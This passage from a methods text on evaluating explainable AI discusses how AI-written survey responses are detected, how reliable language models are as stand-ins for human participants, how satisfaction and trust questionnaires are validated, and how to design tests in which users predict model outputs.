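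Such experiments show what automated respondents can do but don't measure how common they are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a Prolific-funded study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked non-human. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the figure was about 16% of 400. The suspect answers were poor, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, which suggests that the suspect answers came from old-fashioned scripts. In an earlier trial, Prolific's detector correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans.

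Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and treats distinct risks as one, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The low figure is the best available estimate for the better panels, but it could be too low if the detector misses automated respondents unlike those in its trial.

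A more familiar problem is participants who paste in a chatbot's answers. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of respondents to the standard survey on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Nobody knows how many of these suspicions were correct, but errors in the method are unlikely to explain such a large gap. This matters for XAI because 60 of the 206 studies in the review of cultural bias recruited through MTurk. Those studies predate ChatGPT, so the concern applies to anyone repeating them now.

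Ratings and free text are the XAI measures most exposed to fake answers. A satisfaction rating of four out of five is plausible from anyone, and there is no answer key to check it against. Xu and Malkin found that participants suspected of using AI answered six of nine opinion questions differently from everyone else. On one open question, they wrote a median of 31 words and touched on four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. An evaluator who had asked participants to describe how a loan model works could easily mistake such answers for deep understanding.

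Tests with right answers offer some protection. Only 67.4% of the participants suspected of using AI passed the comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though the leading chatbots all answered it correctly. The suspected users had probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves. They also took longer, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, so a minimum time would not have caught them. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) suggests using demanding tasks to detect fully automated respondents, because models playing a person gave believable preferences but dropped the role when the problems became hard. In a test of understanding, however, an undetected model that answers well will make the explanation look better than it is.

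Researchers have tried several defences:

- **Recording copying and pasting** was the most useful signal in Xu and Malkin's study, though it misses anyone who retypes an answer.
- **Blocking copy and paste** backfired on MTurk. Of 51 people, 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies, and 14% left no record of their typing, which suggests that they had disabled the script.
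- **Asking people not to use AI** may help. None of the 50 Prolific members who received this request came under suspicion, compared with 4 of 50 who did not, but the numbers are too small to tell.
- **Odd open questions** can be revealing. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected users named a scientist, and only one of the other respondents did.

Many researchers still rely on their own judgement to spot answers written by language models. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text online reported seeing such answers. They most often mentioned an AI-like style as the sign, and only five used automated detectors. Six had kept these answers in their data without treating them differently. For a small study whose main measure is free text, the surest defence is to watch people answer, in person or on a video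 call.

### Language models in place of participants

Some researchers use language models as participants on purpose, because they are cheap, quick and available in any number. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues had seven models repeat an experiment by Celar and Byrne on counterfactual and causal explanations. The explanations were about either a familiar topic (whether a driver was over the alcohol limit) or an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical was safe). The models rated how helpful each explanation was, predicted the AI's output for new cases and stated their confidence. The two best models reproduced six of the original study's nine statistical results. All the models did best on the predictions and worst on confidence.

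Kenny and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 models and five earlier studies. They measured how closely the models' rankings of the explanations matched people's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| What people did in the original study | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learned from explanations to judge new cases of drink-driving | 0.71 |
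| Classified census records with an AI's help | 0.67 |
| Improved a medical model's training data | 0.57 |
| Rated advice after an imagined loan refusal | 0.51 |

The overall average correlation was 0.65, which is less impressive than it sounds because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, half of which correlate positively with any given ranking, so a model that ranked them at random would get a positive correlation half the time. Two of the strongest models, Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, matched the human order exactly in the drink-driving and census studies but had a correlation of −0.5 in the medical one. In a further task, classifying short biographies, the models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of the main results.

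They also explain when a model's ranking of explanations can be trusted. Its scores may be far from human ones, as long as they are wrong by similar amounts for each explanation. In the drink-driving study, people taught with counterfactuals got 63.6% of new cases right, compared with 59.0% for people given no explanations. A model that scored 20 points too high in both conditions would still rank counterfactuals first, but one that scored 20 points too high with counterfactuals and 26 too high without explanations would reverse the order. An evaluator can only find out how far apart people's scores are in the two conditions by testing people. Rankings are most reliable when that gap is large, which is also when a small human study would be enough.

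Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of why a telephone customer might cancel a contract, and compared its ratings with those of their 48 Prolific participants. The overall correlation was 0.69. This pools four explanations and eight questions, so it rises whenever people and the model both give higher marks for clarity than for transparency, even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest. When they were asked how far an explanation would help someone take the right next step, the correlation was −0.89, so the model ranked the four explanations in almost the opposite order to the people. With only four explanations, the correlation for any single question is very uncertain, but the overall correlation clearly doesn't show whether the model agrees with people on that question.

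Close agreement between language models' answers and people's would justify using models to find confusing instructions or to choose which explanations to test on people first. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to predict another model's outputs from explanations, treats the results as an approximation that can motivate human studies. But agreement would not show that people understand an explanation, because a language model doesn't tire of a list of 27 features and may use information that most applicants would overlook. Agreement on ratings would be even weaker evidence, since even a model that predicted people's ratings perfectly would be predicting only their satisfaction. A lender with ten versions of a refusal letter could reasonably use models to pick three to test with applicants, as long as it recognizes that the clearest version may be among the seven it discards.

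## Questionnaires on satisfaction, trust and perceived understanding

Evaluators measure satisfaction, trust and perceived understanding by asking people about them, usually with a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use one. These questionnaires vary widely in quality, and even a well-made one records only what people believe they have understood.

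### How a rating scale is built and scored

A questionnaire consists of items, usually statements such as "I understand how the system decides". The loan applicant answers each one on a Likert scale, for example from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Misreading one word can change an answer, so developers combine several items on the same subject into a scale, and the evaluator adds up or averages the answers. Eight five-point items give a total between 8 and 40.

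Some items are worded negatively, such as "The explanation contains irrelevant details". The evaluator reverses the answers to these items before adding up the score, so a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2. If half the items are negative, a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle of the range instead of near the top.

Questionnaire developers start with more items than they need. In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) took 33 items from four earlier instruments and wrote seven more about interaction. They merged overlapping items until 32 remained, and kept 18 after consulting experts. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed six experts, discussed the wording with five lay people and ran a pilot with 89 participants before their main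 survey. Borrowing items saves work, but scores on two scales may then agree simply because the scales share questions.

### Five scales and what they contain

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still uses all eight items, with only small changes of wording. Holzinger and others published the System Causability Scale in 2020, adapting a short questionnaire on the usability of industrial systems. The most common trust questionnaire, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, dates from 2000 and was meant for automation in general. Hart and Staveland developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in the 1980s to measure the workload of people such as pilots. Wijekoon and colleagues developed the XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) scale.

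| Scale | Items | What participants rate | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8, from 1 to 5 | Whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed, complete and useful | "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool |
| System Causability Scale | 10, from 1 to 5 | Whether explanations were understandable, timely and adjustable in detail | "I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner" |
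| Jian trust scale | 12, from 1 to 7 | Trust (seven items) and distrust (five items) | "I am wary of the system" |
| NASA-TLX | 6, from 0 to 100 | Mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance | "How mentally demanding was the task?" |
| XEQ | 18, from 1 to 5 | A whole session with several explanations | "The experience progressed sensibly" |

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. Their scale therefore mixes satisfaction with perceived understanding, and the sample item in the table also concerns trust. To separate the three, an evaluator can report the items individually or shorten the list. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used a similar list that focused on the feeling of satisfaction.

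The XEQ scale suits conversations in which a user receives several explanations. For example, a loan applicant might ask a chatbot why the lender refused him, what would help next time, and how the lender calculated his risk score. If a questionnaire then asked him about "this explanation", he would be unsure which answer to rate.

NASA-TLX measures how much effort a task takes, not the quality of an explanation. It is useful when two explanations get similar ratings but one exhausts a loan officer with forty files to process. The evaluator can average the six NASA-TLX ratings, or weight them by asking the officer which demand in each pair contributed more to her workload.

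### Whether experts think the items fit

Validation is the collection of evidence that a scale measures what its name promises. Developers often begin with content validity, which means asking experts whether the items cover the subject. In the classic method, each expert marks every item as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The content validity ratio of an item is:

(experts rating it essential − N/2) / (N/2)

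N is the number of experts. If nine out of ten rate an item essential, the ratio is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.8. If five do, it is 0, and if fewer do, it is negative.

Hoffman and colleagues collected ratings from 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers. They counted "useful" answers as well as "essential" ones, which makes the test easier to pass. The average ratio was still below the recommended minimum of 0.50 among raters with doctorates (0.43), though above it among computer scientists (0.60). A ratio of 0.43 means about 72% of the raters considered a typical item at least useful.

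The first item also changed after the experts had rated it. They saw "I understand this explanation of how the [tool] works", but the published scale has "From the explanation, I understand how the [tool] works". A refused applicant could agree with the original wording and disagree with the published one, because an explanation can be easy to follow without making clear how the tool works.

For the XEQ scale, Wijekoon and colleagues asked 13 experts how relevant each item was and kept those that more than 75% considered relevant. All 13 agreed on only four of the 18 items. Expert ratings are a reasonable way to remove unsuitable questions, but they are opinions about wording and cannot show whether applicants who agree with an item are right about the model.

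### Whether the items agree with one another

If several items measure the same thing, people who score high on one should score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha summarises this internal consistency in a number that is usually between 0 and 1, and many researchers accept 0.7 or more. When all items vary by about the same amount, alpha depends only on the number of items (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

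alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five items with an average correlation of 0.7 give an alpha of 3.5 / 3.8, or about 0.92. Alpha also rises with the number of items. With an average correlation of 0.3, five items give 0.68 and 20 items give 0.90, so a long scale can reach a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related.

Evaluators can also use the formula to check published figures. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 for their eight items. A correlation of 0.71 would give an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, so one figure is probably wrong. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) found an alpha of 0.746 for the same scale. Alpha describes one group's answers, so evaluators need to recalculate it for their own participants.

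A scale can have a perfect Cronbach's alpha without measuring comprehension. Suppose 100 applicants read a fluent paragraph that wrongly says a missing checking account counted against them. Half like the style and give every item a 5, while the other half find it cold and give every item a 2. Alpha is then exactly 1, even though all 100 applicants are wrong about the account, because it is calculated only from the ratings and uses no information about the lender's model.

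Selecting questionnaire items for consistency can remove items about understanding. Among the 18 XEQ items, "The experience has improved my understanding of how the AI system works" had the weakest correlation with the total score (0.62), so a developer who shortened the scale by dropping the least consistent items would start with this one. The strongest correlation (0.85) was for the statement that the experience answered all of the user's explanation needs.

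### How many things a scale measures

Alpha cannot show whether a scale measures one thing or several, so developers use factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer in similar ways. Each group suggests an underlying factor, and an item's loading is the strength of its link with that factor. Exploratory factor analysis finds the groups, and confirmatory factor analysis tests whether a proposed grouping reproduces the correlations in the data. Developers name the factors themselves, and the statistics cannot confirm that the names are right.

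Jian and others concluded in 2000 that trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single dimension, because ratings of the two correlated at about −0.95. Many researchers therefore reverse-score the five distrust items and average all 12. Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice on 1,485 US members of the Prolific panel. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other, for example when the chatbot answered that the sky is brown. Participants filled in the trust scale after each video.

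The single-factor model fitted the answers badly. The CFI, a common measure of fit, should be at least 0.95. It was 0.887 with one factor and 0.952 with separate factors for trust and distrust. The RMSEA, a measure of remaining error, should be below 0.06. It fell from 0.157 with one factor to 0.103 with two, which was still too high. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, much weaker than the original −0.95. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* found a correlation of −0.6 with a German version of a trust-in-automation scale.

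Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately, because a combined score can hide differences between users. A loan officer who has just met the system might score 2 for both trust and distrust. Her colleague, who trusts it with salaried applicants but not with seasonal workers, might score 5 for trust and 6 for distrust. Their combined scores would be nearly identical, at 3.67 and 3.75.

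Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the items could also explain the two factors. All the distrust items are worded negatively, and some people misread or skip over negative items, which alone can make these items group together. Separate scores are still the safer choice, because they lose no information if the two factors are really one.

The factors also depend on which items the developer includes. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) started from 33 items and found two different factors, cognitive trust (18 items) and affective trust (9 items). Their alphas of 0.98 and 0.96 are so high that many items are probably near-duplicates. For the XEQ scale, Wijekoon and colleagues assigned the items to four dimensions (learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement), but their exploratory analysis found one dominant factor, so evaluators have better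 grounds for reporting the total than four separate scores.

### Whether scores differ when they should

A useful scale should give a good explanation a higher score than a bad one. Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of familiar technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, with a p-value just under 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The published scale has a maximum of 40, so either the volunteers answered a longer version or the 42.75 is a mistake.

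Larger tests gave clearer results. In the pilot of the XEQ scale, 238 people rated sample sessions with a course adviser or a welfare system. Good sessions averaged about 71 out of 90, and deliberately poor ones about 58. When 35 of the students answered again four weeks later, their two scores had a correlation of 0.76. In the trust study, the competent chatbot scored 4.57 out of 7 for trust and the failing one scored 2.00.

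The bad versions in these tests were easy to recognise. Hoffman and colleagues used sparse explanations padded with irrelevant details, the poor XEQ sessions ignored the user's questions, and the failing chatbot got basic facts wrong. A harder test would compare an accurate loan explanation with an equally fluent one that reversed the role of the checking account. If both received the same ratings, the scale would be measuring presentation. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (2023) instead compared people's answers with quantitative metrics, but agreement with a metric would not show that people understood the model either.

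Researchers have continued to publish new scales. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, measure both how transparent a technology seems and how transparent people want it to be. For example, a loan applicant might find a lender's system opaque but not want it to be more transparent. Rossberg and colleagues' scale covers individual input features, because an explanation that gives "low character" as the reason for a decision is useless to an applicant who does not know what the lender means by "character".

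| Scale | Who took part in the validation | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 35 people at an XAI meeting; 8 volunteers | Most raters found the items useful; weak evidence that scores separate good explanations from bad |
| System Causability Scale | One small medical pilot | Very little so far |
| Jian trust scale, scored in two parts | 1,485 US panel members watching videos | Telling a competent AI from one that obviously fails |
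| XEQ | 13 experts; 238 students and people eligible to play welfare applicants | Rating the overall quality of a session |
| TechTra | 191 survey participants, 23 design professionals and 73 people in a laboratory | Comparing perceived with desired transparency |
| Feature Understandability Scale | Panel members in six English-speaking countries, rating nine features | Ranking features by how well people think they understand them |

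One expert whom Rossberg and colleagues interviewed objected that it was circular to measure understanding with items containing the word "understanding". Hein and colleagues state that their scales cannot determine whether users have an accurate mental model, and that evaluators need knowledge questions for that. They add that users may fail to notice a lack of transparency because they do not understand what the technology is doing.

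### What "understanding" means in a questionnaire

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, shows that studies use "understanding" to mean different things. The review selected 82 user studies from 13,860 search results. Some measured understanding with statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable", which record how users feel about the text. Others tested users' knowledge of the model by calculating an "Error in Understanding", the gap between how important each feature was to the model and how important users thought it was.

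Wordings from other instruments fall between these two, at least on the surface:

| Wording or measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| "Explanations are easily understandable" | A feeling about the explanation |
| "I understand how the model works" | A belief about one's own grasp of the model |
| "I know what will happen the next time I use the system" | A belief about one's own ability to predict |
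| Difference between a feature's real importance and the user's estimate of it | Knowledge |

The third wording comes from a trust scale that Madsen and Gregor published in 2000. Participants can answer it without making a prediction, although it sounds like a prediction test. An evaluator can turn it into one by showing participants an application and asking what the model will decide.

### An experiment that measured only perceptions

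Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether written explanations help people reading XAI charts. They chose seven visualisations, including a chart of the features behind a credit-risk model and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a text for each from the image and some background on the model being explained. The 128 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw every visualisation both with and without its text, in random order. Each time, they rated the statement "I understand how the model works" and their trust in the prediction.

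Average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 with the texts, and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven visualisations. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read texts by an older model, showed similar gains. Fifty-three of the 128 participants failed at least one of three checks on attention and honesty, but the result for the other 75 was almost the same.

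The experiment is evidence that adding a clear text to a chart makes people feel they understand the model better and report more trust in its predictions. It provides no evidence that their understanding improved, because nobody had to predict an output or name an important feature. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the text for the circuit board was roughly 200 words long. The texts may have reduced the time people needed to work out the charts, or many people may have only skimmed them.

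The rise in trust is also hard to attribute to understanding. The circuit-board text included an earlier study's finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system even without learning how it works. Truss and colleagues calculate that perceived understanding accounts for nearly all of the gain in trust. But the same people gave both ratings at the same time, and a general liking for the texts would produce the same pattern. The study had no placebo text to rule this out. Truss and colleagues accept that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding, and recommend comprehension checks and tests of whether users can spot errors.

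### What questionnaires do well

Questionnaires are cheap. Scharowski and colleagues paid 1,500 people £1.50 each, or £2,250 before fees, for a study that took about 11 minutes per person. Evaluators also don't need an answer key, so they can use a questionnaire when nobody knows exactly why the model produced an output. They can repeat a short questionnaire during a task. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust several times, because a single surprising error can change it quickly.

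Standard scales also let researchers compare studies, as long as they keep the wording unchanged. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the trust questionnaires they use. Even replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence" may change how people respond, and few researchers check the altered version.

Questionnaires are useful when opinions matter, such as when a lender wants to know whether staff will accept a new tool or whether applicants will find a refusal letter insulting. Hein and colleagues cite studies in which greater transparency increased people's trust, positive feelings and willingness to use a technology. Hoffman and colleagues point out that many users may be willing to adopt a system based on a shallow explanation. A satisfaction score can therefore be a fair guide to whether people will use a system but a poor guide to how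 well they will use it.

### Why ratings come out too high

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. All the items on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and the XEQ scale are worded positively, so this tendency inflates their scores. Someone who ticks "somewhat agree" for all 18 XEQ items without reading them scores 72 out of 90, slightly above the average for the good sessions in the pilot.

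Negative items can make a questionnaire harder to use. Hoffman and colleagues dropped their only negative item because many raters found it confusing, and Hein and colleagues avoided such items to keep their scales easy to use. Another option is to replace agreement with a direct question, such as "How predictable are the system's decisions?", with answers from "not at all" to "completely", so that people have no statement to agree with.

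Participants may also want to please the researcher. In a study like Truss and colleagues', people who see the same chart with and without a text can easily guess which version the researchers prefer. Showing each person only one version hides the comparison. It also helps not to tell participants that the person running the study designed the explanation.

Fluent wording is a particular problem now that language models write so many explanations. A polished paragraph can raise ratings of clarity, completeness and trust whether or not it describes the model correctly. To separate style from content, an evaluator can have the same language model write a placebo text of similar length and polish, and compare the ratings. If the two texts score alike, the ratings reflect the style rather than the content.

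## Tests in which users predict what the AI will do

In a simulation test, participants predict an AI's outputs, and the evaluator compares their predictions with the actual outputs. The score shows how well participants understand the AI, provided they cannot find the right answers another way.

### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, the test cases are new to the participants. With the lender's model, a typical test has four steps:

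1. The participant sees a loan application with an explanation and predicts whether the model approved or refused it.
2. She learns what the model decided. She repeats these two steps for 20 applications, so that she can work out how the explanations relate to the decisions.
3. She predicts the model's decisions on 20 new applications. The evaluator now hides the decisions and gives no feedback.
4. The evaluator counts how many of the 20 predictions match the model's decisions, including any decisions that were wrong.

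If a user who sees explanations correctly predicts 14 of 20 AI outputs, her score is 70%. Another group takes the same test without explanations. If that group averages 60% and the group with explanations averages 70%, the gain from the explanations is 10 percentage points.

The mix of outputs in the test affects participants' scores. If the model refuses 15 of the 20 test applications, a participant who predicts a refusal every time scores 75%. With ten approvals and ten refusals, the same strategy scores 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

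One person's score is also imprecise. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no predictions will get 14 or more right about 6% of the time, so a score of 70% is weak evidence that the participant has learned anything. A score of 80% is strong evidence, because a guesser will get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time.

### Counterfactual simulation

In counterfactual simulation, participants see a case and the AI's output for it, then predict what the AI would do if the case were different. The evaluator might show the applicant his refused 48-month application with its explanation, then ask what the model would decide if he repaid over 30 months. A comparison group answers the same question without seeing the explanation.

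In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used this test with a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. A program changed the sentence to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and participants predicted the new output. One explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the main words supporting a positive classification. Both words were still in the changed sentence, which suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Three of six participants predicted the output correctly before seeing this explanation or one of another kind, and five of six did afterwards.

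If most changes to the input leave the output the same, participants can score well by always predicting the original output. Hase and Bansal therefore chose changes that had a 50% chance of altering the output.

### Participants who ignore the AI

Many AI systems do tasks that people can do themselves. Suppose an AI labels 20 photographs as cats or dogs and gets four wrong. A participant who ignores the AI and names every animal correctly will match its output 16 times and score 80%, but predict none of its errors. Another participant has noticed that the AI tends to label any animal on a sofa as a cat. He predicts 13 of its 16 correct outputs and three of its four errors, so he also scores 80%.

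| | AI right (16 cases) | AI wrong (4 cases) | All 20 cases | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI and names the animal | 16 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Has partly learned how the AI decides | 13 | 3 | 80% | 78% |

Scoring predictions of the AI's errors separately reveals the difference. With only four errors, though, one answer moves that score by 25 points, so evaluators often include more errors than the AI would normally make. If half the test cases are errors, the participant who ignores the AI scores 50% overall. But the overall score then no longer estimates how well people would predict the AI in everyday use, where it is usually right.

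In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) accounted for differences in prior knowledge by telling all 139 participants what each photograph showed. They hid the AI's output and asked whether the AI had classified the photograph correctly, which it had in half the cases. Participants saw heatmaps, including ones from SHAP and GradCAM (another common method), or a list of the AI's top three guesses with its confidence in each.

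| Correct judgements | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top guesses | 75.2% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 78.4% | 42.1% | 60.3% |
| SHAP heatmap | 33.5% | 78.1% | 55.8% |

The overall scores for the two kinds of heatmap were close, but participants judged the AI to be right in about 68% of cases with GradCAM and 28% with SHAP. Each kind of heatmap mostly pushed people towards one answer and did little to help them tell correct outputs from errors. The confidence figures were more useful, although they give no reasons for the output.

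Evaluators can also choose a task in which prior knowledge doesn't help, which is why Baer and colleagues used artificial curves. The drawback is that professionals bring knowledge to their work, and a loan officer may get more from an explanation than someone who has never assessed an application.

### Explanations that give the answer away

A prediction test is pointless if the explanation gives away the model's decision, for example by beginning "The reason for this refusal is". Feature attributions can also reveal the output, though less obviously. LIME, which scores features much as SHAP does, includes an estimate of the model's output in its explanations. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output, so participants can often predict the decision by checking whether the positive or negative scores are larger in total.

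In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a program trained on 1,000 cases predicted a model's outputs for new cases with 88.7% accuracy. When it also received the LIME explanation of each new case, its accuracy was 100%.

Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies in which participants predicted the outputs for the same cases that the explanations described. In their own forward simulation test, Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining only the training cases. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, also hid explanations during the test. Baer and colleagues kept explanations on the screen, but their heatmaps marked only the location of the decisive part of the curve. Participants still had to look at the curve to see whether that part was a peak (class A) or a valley (class B).

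Hiding explanations requires participants to remember what they learned, which some people in Hase and Bansal's study found difficult. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training examples during the test so that the score would depend less on memory.

In counterfactual simulation, users see an explanation of the original case and predict the output for a changed one. This makes the explanation less likely to give away the answer, but it still can. If a loan applicant reads that the model would have approved a 24-month loan, asking him about a 24-month loan tests only whether he has read the explanation. To test whether he can apply it, researchers can ask about a 30-month loan or about another applicant.

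### Three early experiments

Hase and Bansal ran the first experiment that dealt with both problems. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The experiment compared five kinds of explanation. The model's output was correct for half of the cases and wrong for the other half.

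Only two of 20 overlapping comparisons gave significant results, and one in 20 would be expected to do so by chance if no explanation had any effect. LIME raised users' accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points from about 71%, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20 points. Explanations that showed the most similar example the model had learned raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points from about 63%, with an interval from about 1 to 18 points.

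Colin and colleagues objected that all participants had predicted the cases first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have raised the second score. Practice alone probably had little effect, since several kinds of explanation changed accuracy by less than two points. Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings did not clearly indicate which explanations helped.

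Colin and colleagues put different people in each condition and added a placebo, a heatmap of the parts of the image that would naturally catch the eye, computed without the AI. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied five images with the AI's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones, and did this three times. The study used six kinds of heatmap and three tasks. In one task, the AI told huskies from wolves and had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. Another AI sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape, and a third often confused two species of fox.

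| Average accuracy | No explanation | Placebo | Best of six heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% |
| Two species of fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

Colin and colleagues measure a method's utility by dividing users' accuracy with that method by users' accuracy without explanations. The best method for huskies and wolves has a utility of 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34. Heatmaps helped with huskies and wolves and with leaves, but not with foxes. No method was best at everything, and the most useful one for leaves was one of the two least useful for huskies and wolves.

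Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. For example, a heatmap that highlights snow behind a husky makes the AI's rule fairly obvious, but one that highlights a fox's ears does not show whether their shape, size or colour matters. In support of this explanation, they found that heatmaps were less useful in tasks where the highlighted areas of the two classes looked alike. This correlation is based on only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could explain it.

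For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one test, participants saw a photograph of a bird with four heatmaps, one for each of four species, and chose the species they thought the model had predicted. The species names were hidden, so knowing about birds helped little. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. With GradCAM heatmaps, participants identified the model's prediction 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong.

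Participants did worse with BagNet, a model that always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap. The heatmaps therefore always showed the answer, but participants had trouble reading them and identified the predicted class in only 50.4% of cases where the model was right and 30.0% where it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues also showed people a single prediction with its explanation and asked whether they believed the prediction. Across four methods, participants believed 54% to 67% of the wrong bird predictions. This test measures belief rather than the ability to predict the model's output. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for hiding some of the values that certain models use to make decisions, so low scores for those models may partly reflect how the researchers presented the models.

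### How correct an explanation has to be

In all three experiments, the kinds of explanation differed in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness. Baer and colleagues varied only how correct the heatmaps were. They built each curve from 200 points of random ups and downs and added a peak or a valley 30 points wide. The random part contained bumps of similar size, so the decisive peak or valley was hard to find without the heatmap. They made a heatmap less correct by shifting it sideways, so that at 70% correctness it covered 21 of the 30 decisive points.

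Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps with only one level of correctness. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Afterwards, they described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy | Stated the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
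| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but the result for 85% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues suggest that heatmaps become almost useless below some threshold between 70% and 100% correctness.

With fully correct heatmaps, participants averaged 69%, but few scored near that figure, so reporting only the average would misrepresent how well most of them understood the AI. Their scores formed two clusters, one near 50% and one much higher. The higher cluster included the 23 people who got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. If everyone had guessed, fewer than one person in a group of this size would be expected to score that high. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone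 slightly worse.

Those who learned seem to have learned early. With fully correct heatmaps, the group's average was reliably above 50% by the seventh training case. At the other levels, the average was never reliably above 50% during training.

Predicting the AI and describing its rule were partly separate abilities. Of the 23 people who predicted accurately with fully correct heatmaps, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine described a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to react to the shape under the highlighted area without being able to describe it. At 85% correctness, 17 people stated the rule, but only eight of them got at least 16 predictions right, perhaps because the heatmap highlighted an area slightly to one side of the decisive part. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and not the curve, so some participants may never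 have understood what the highlighting was for.

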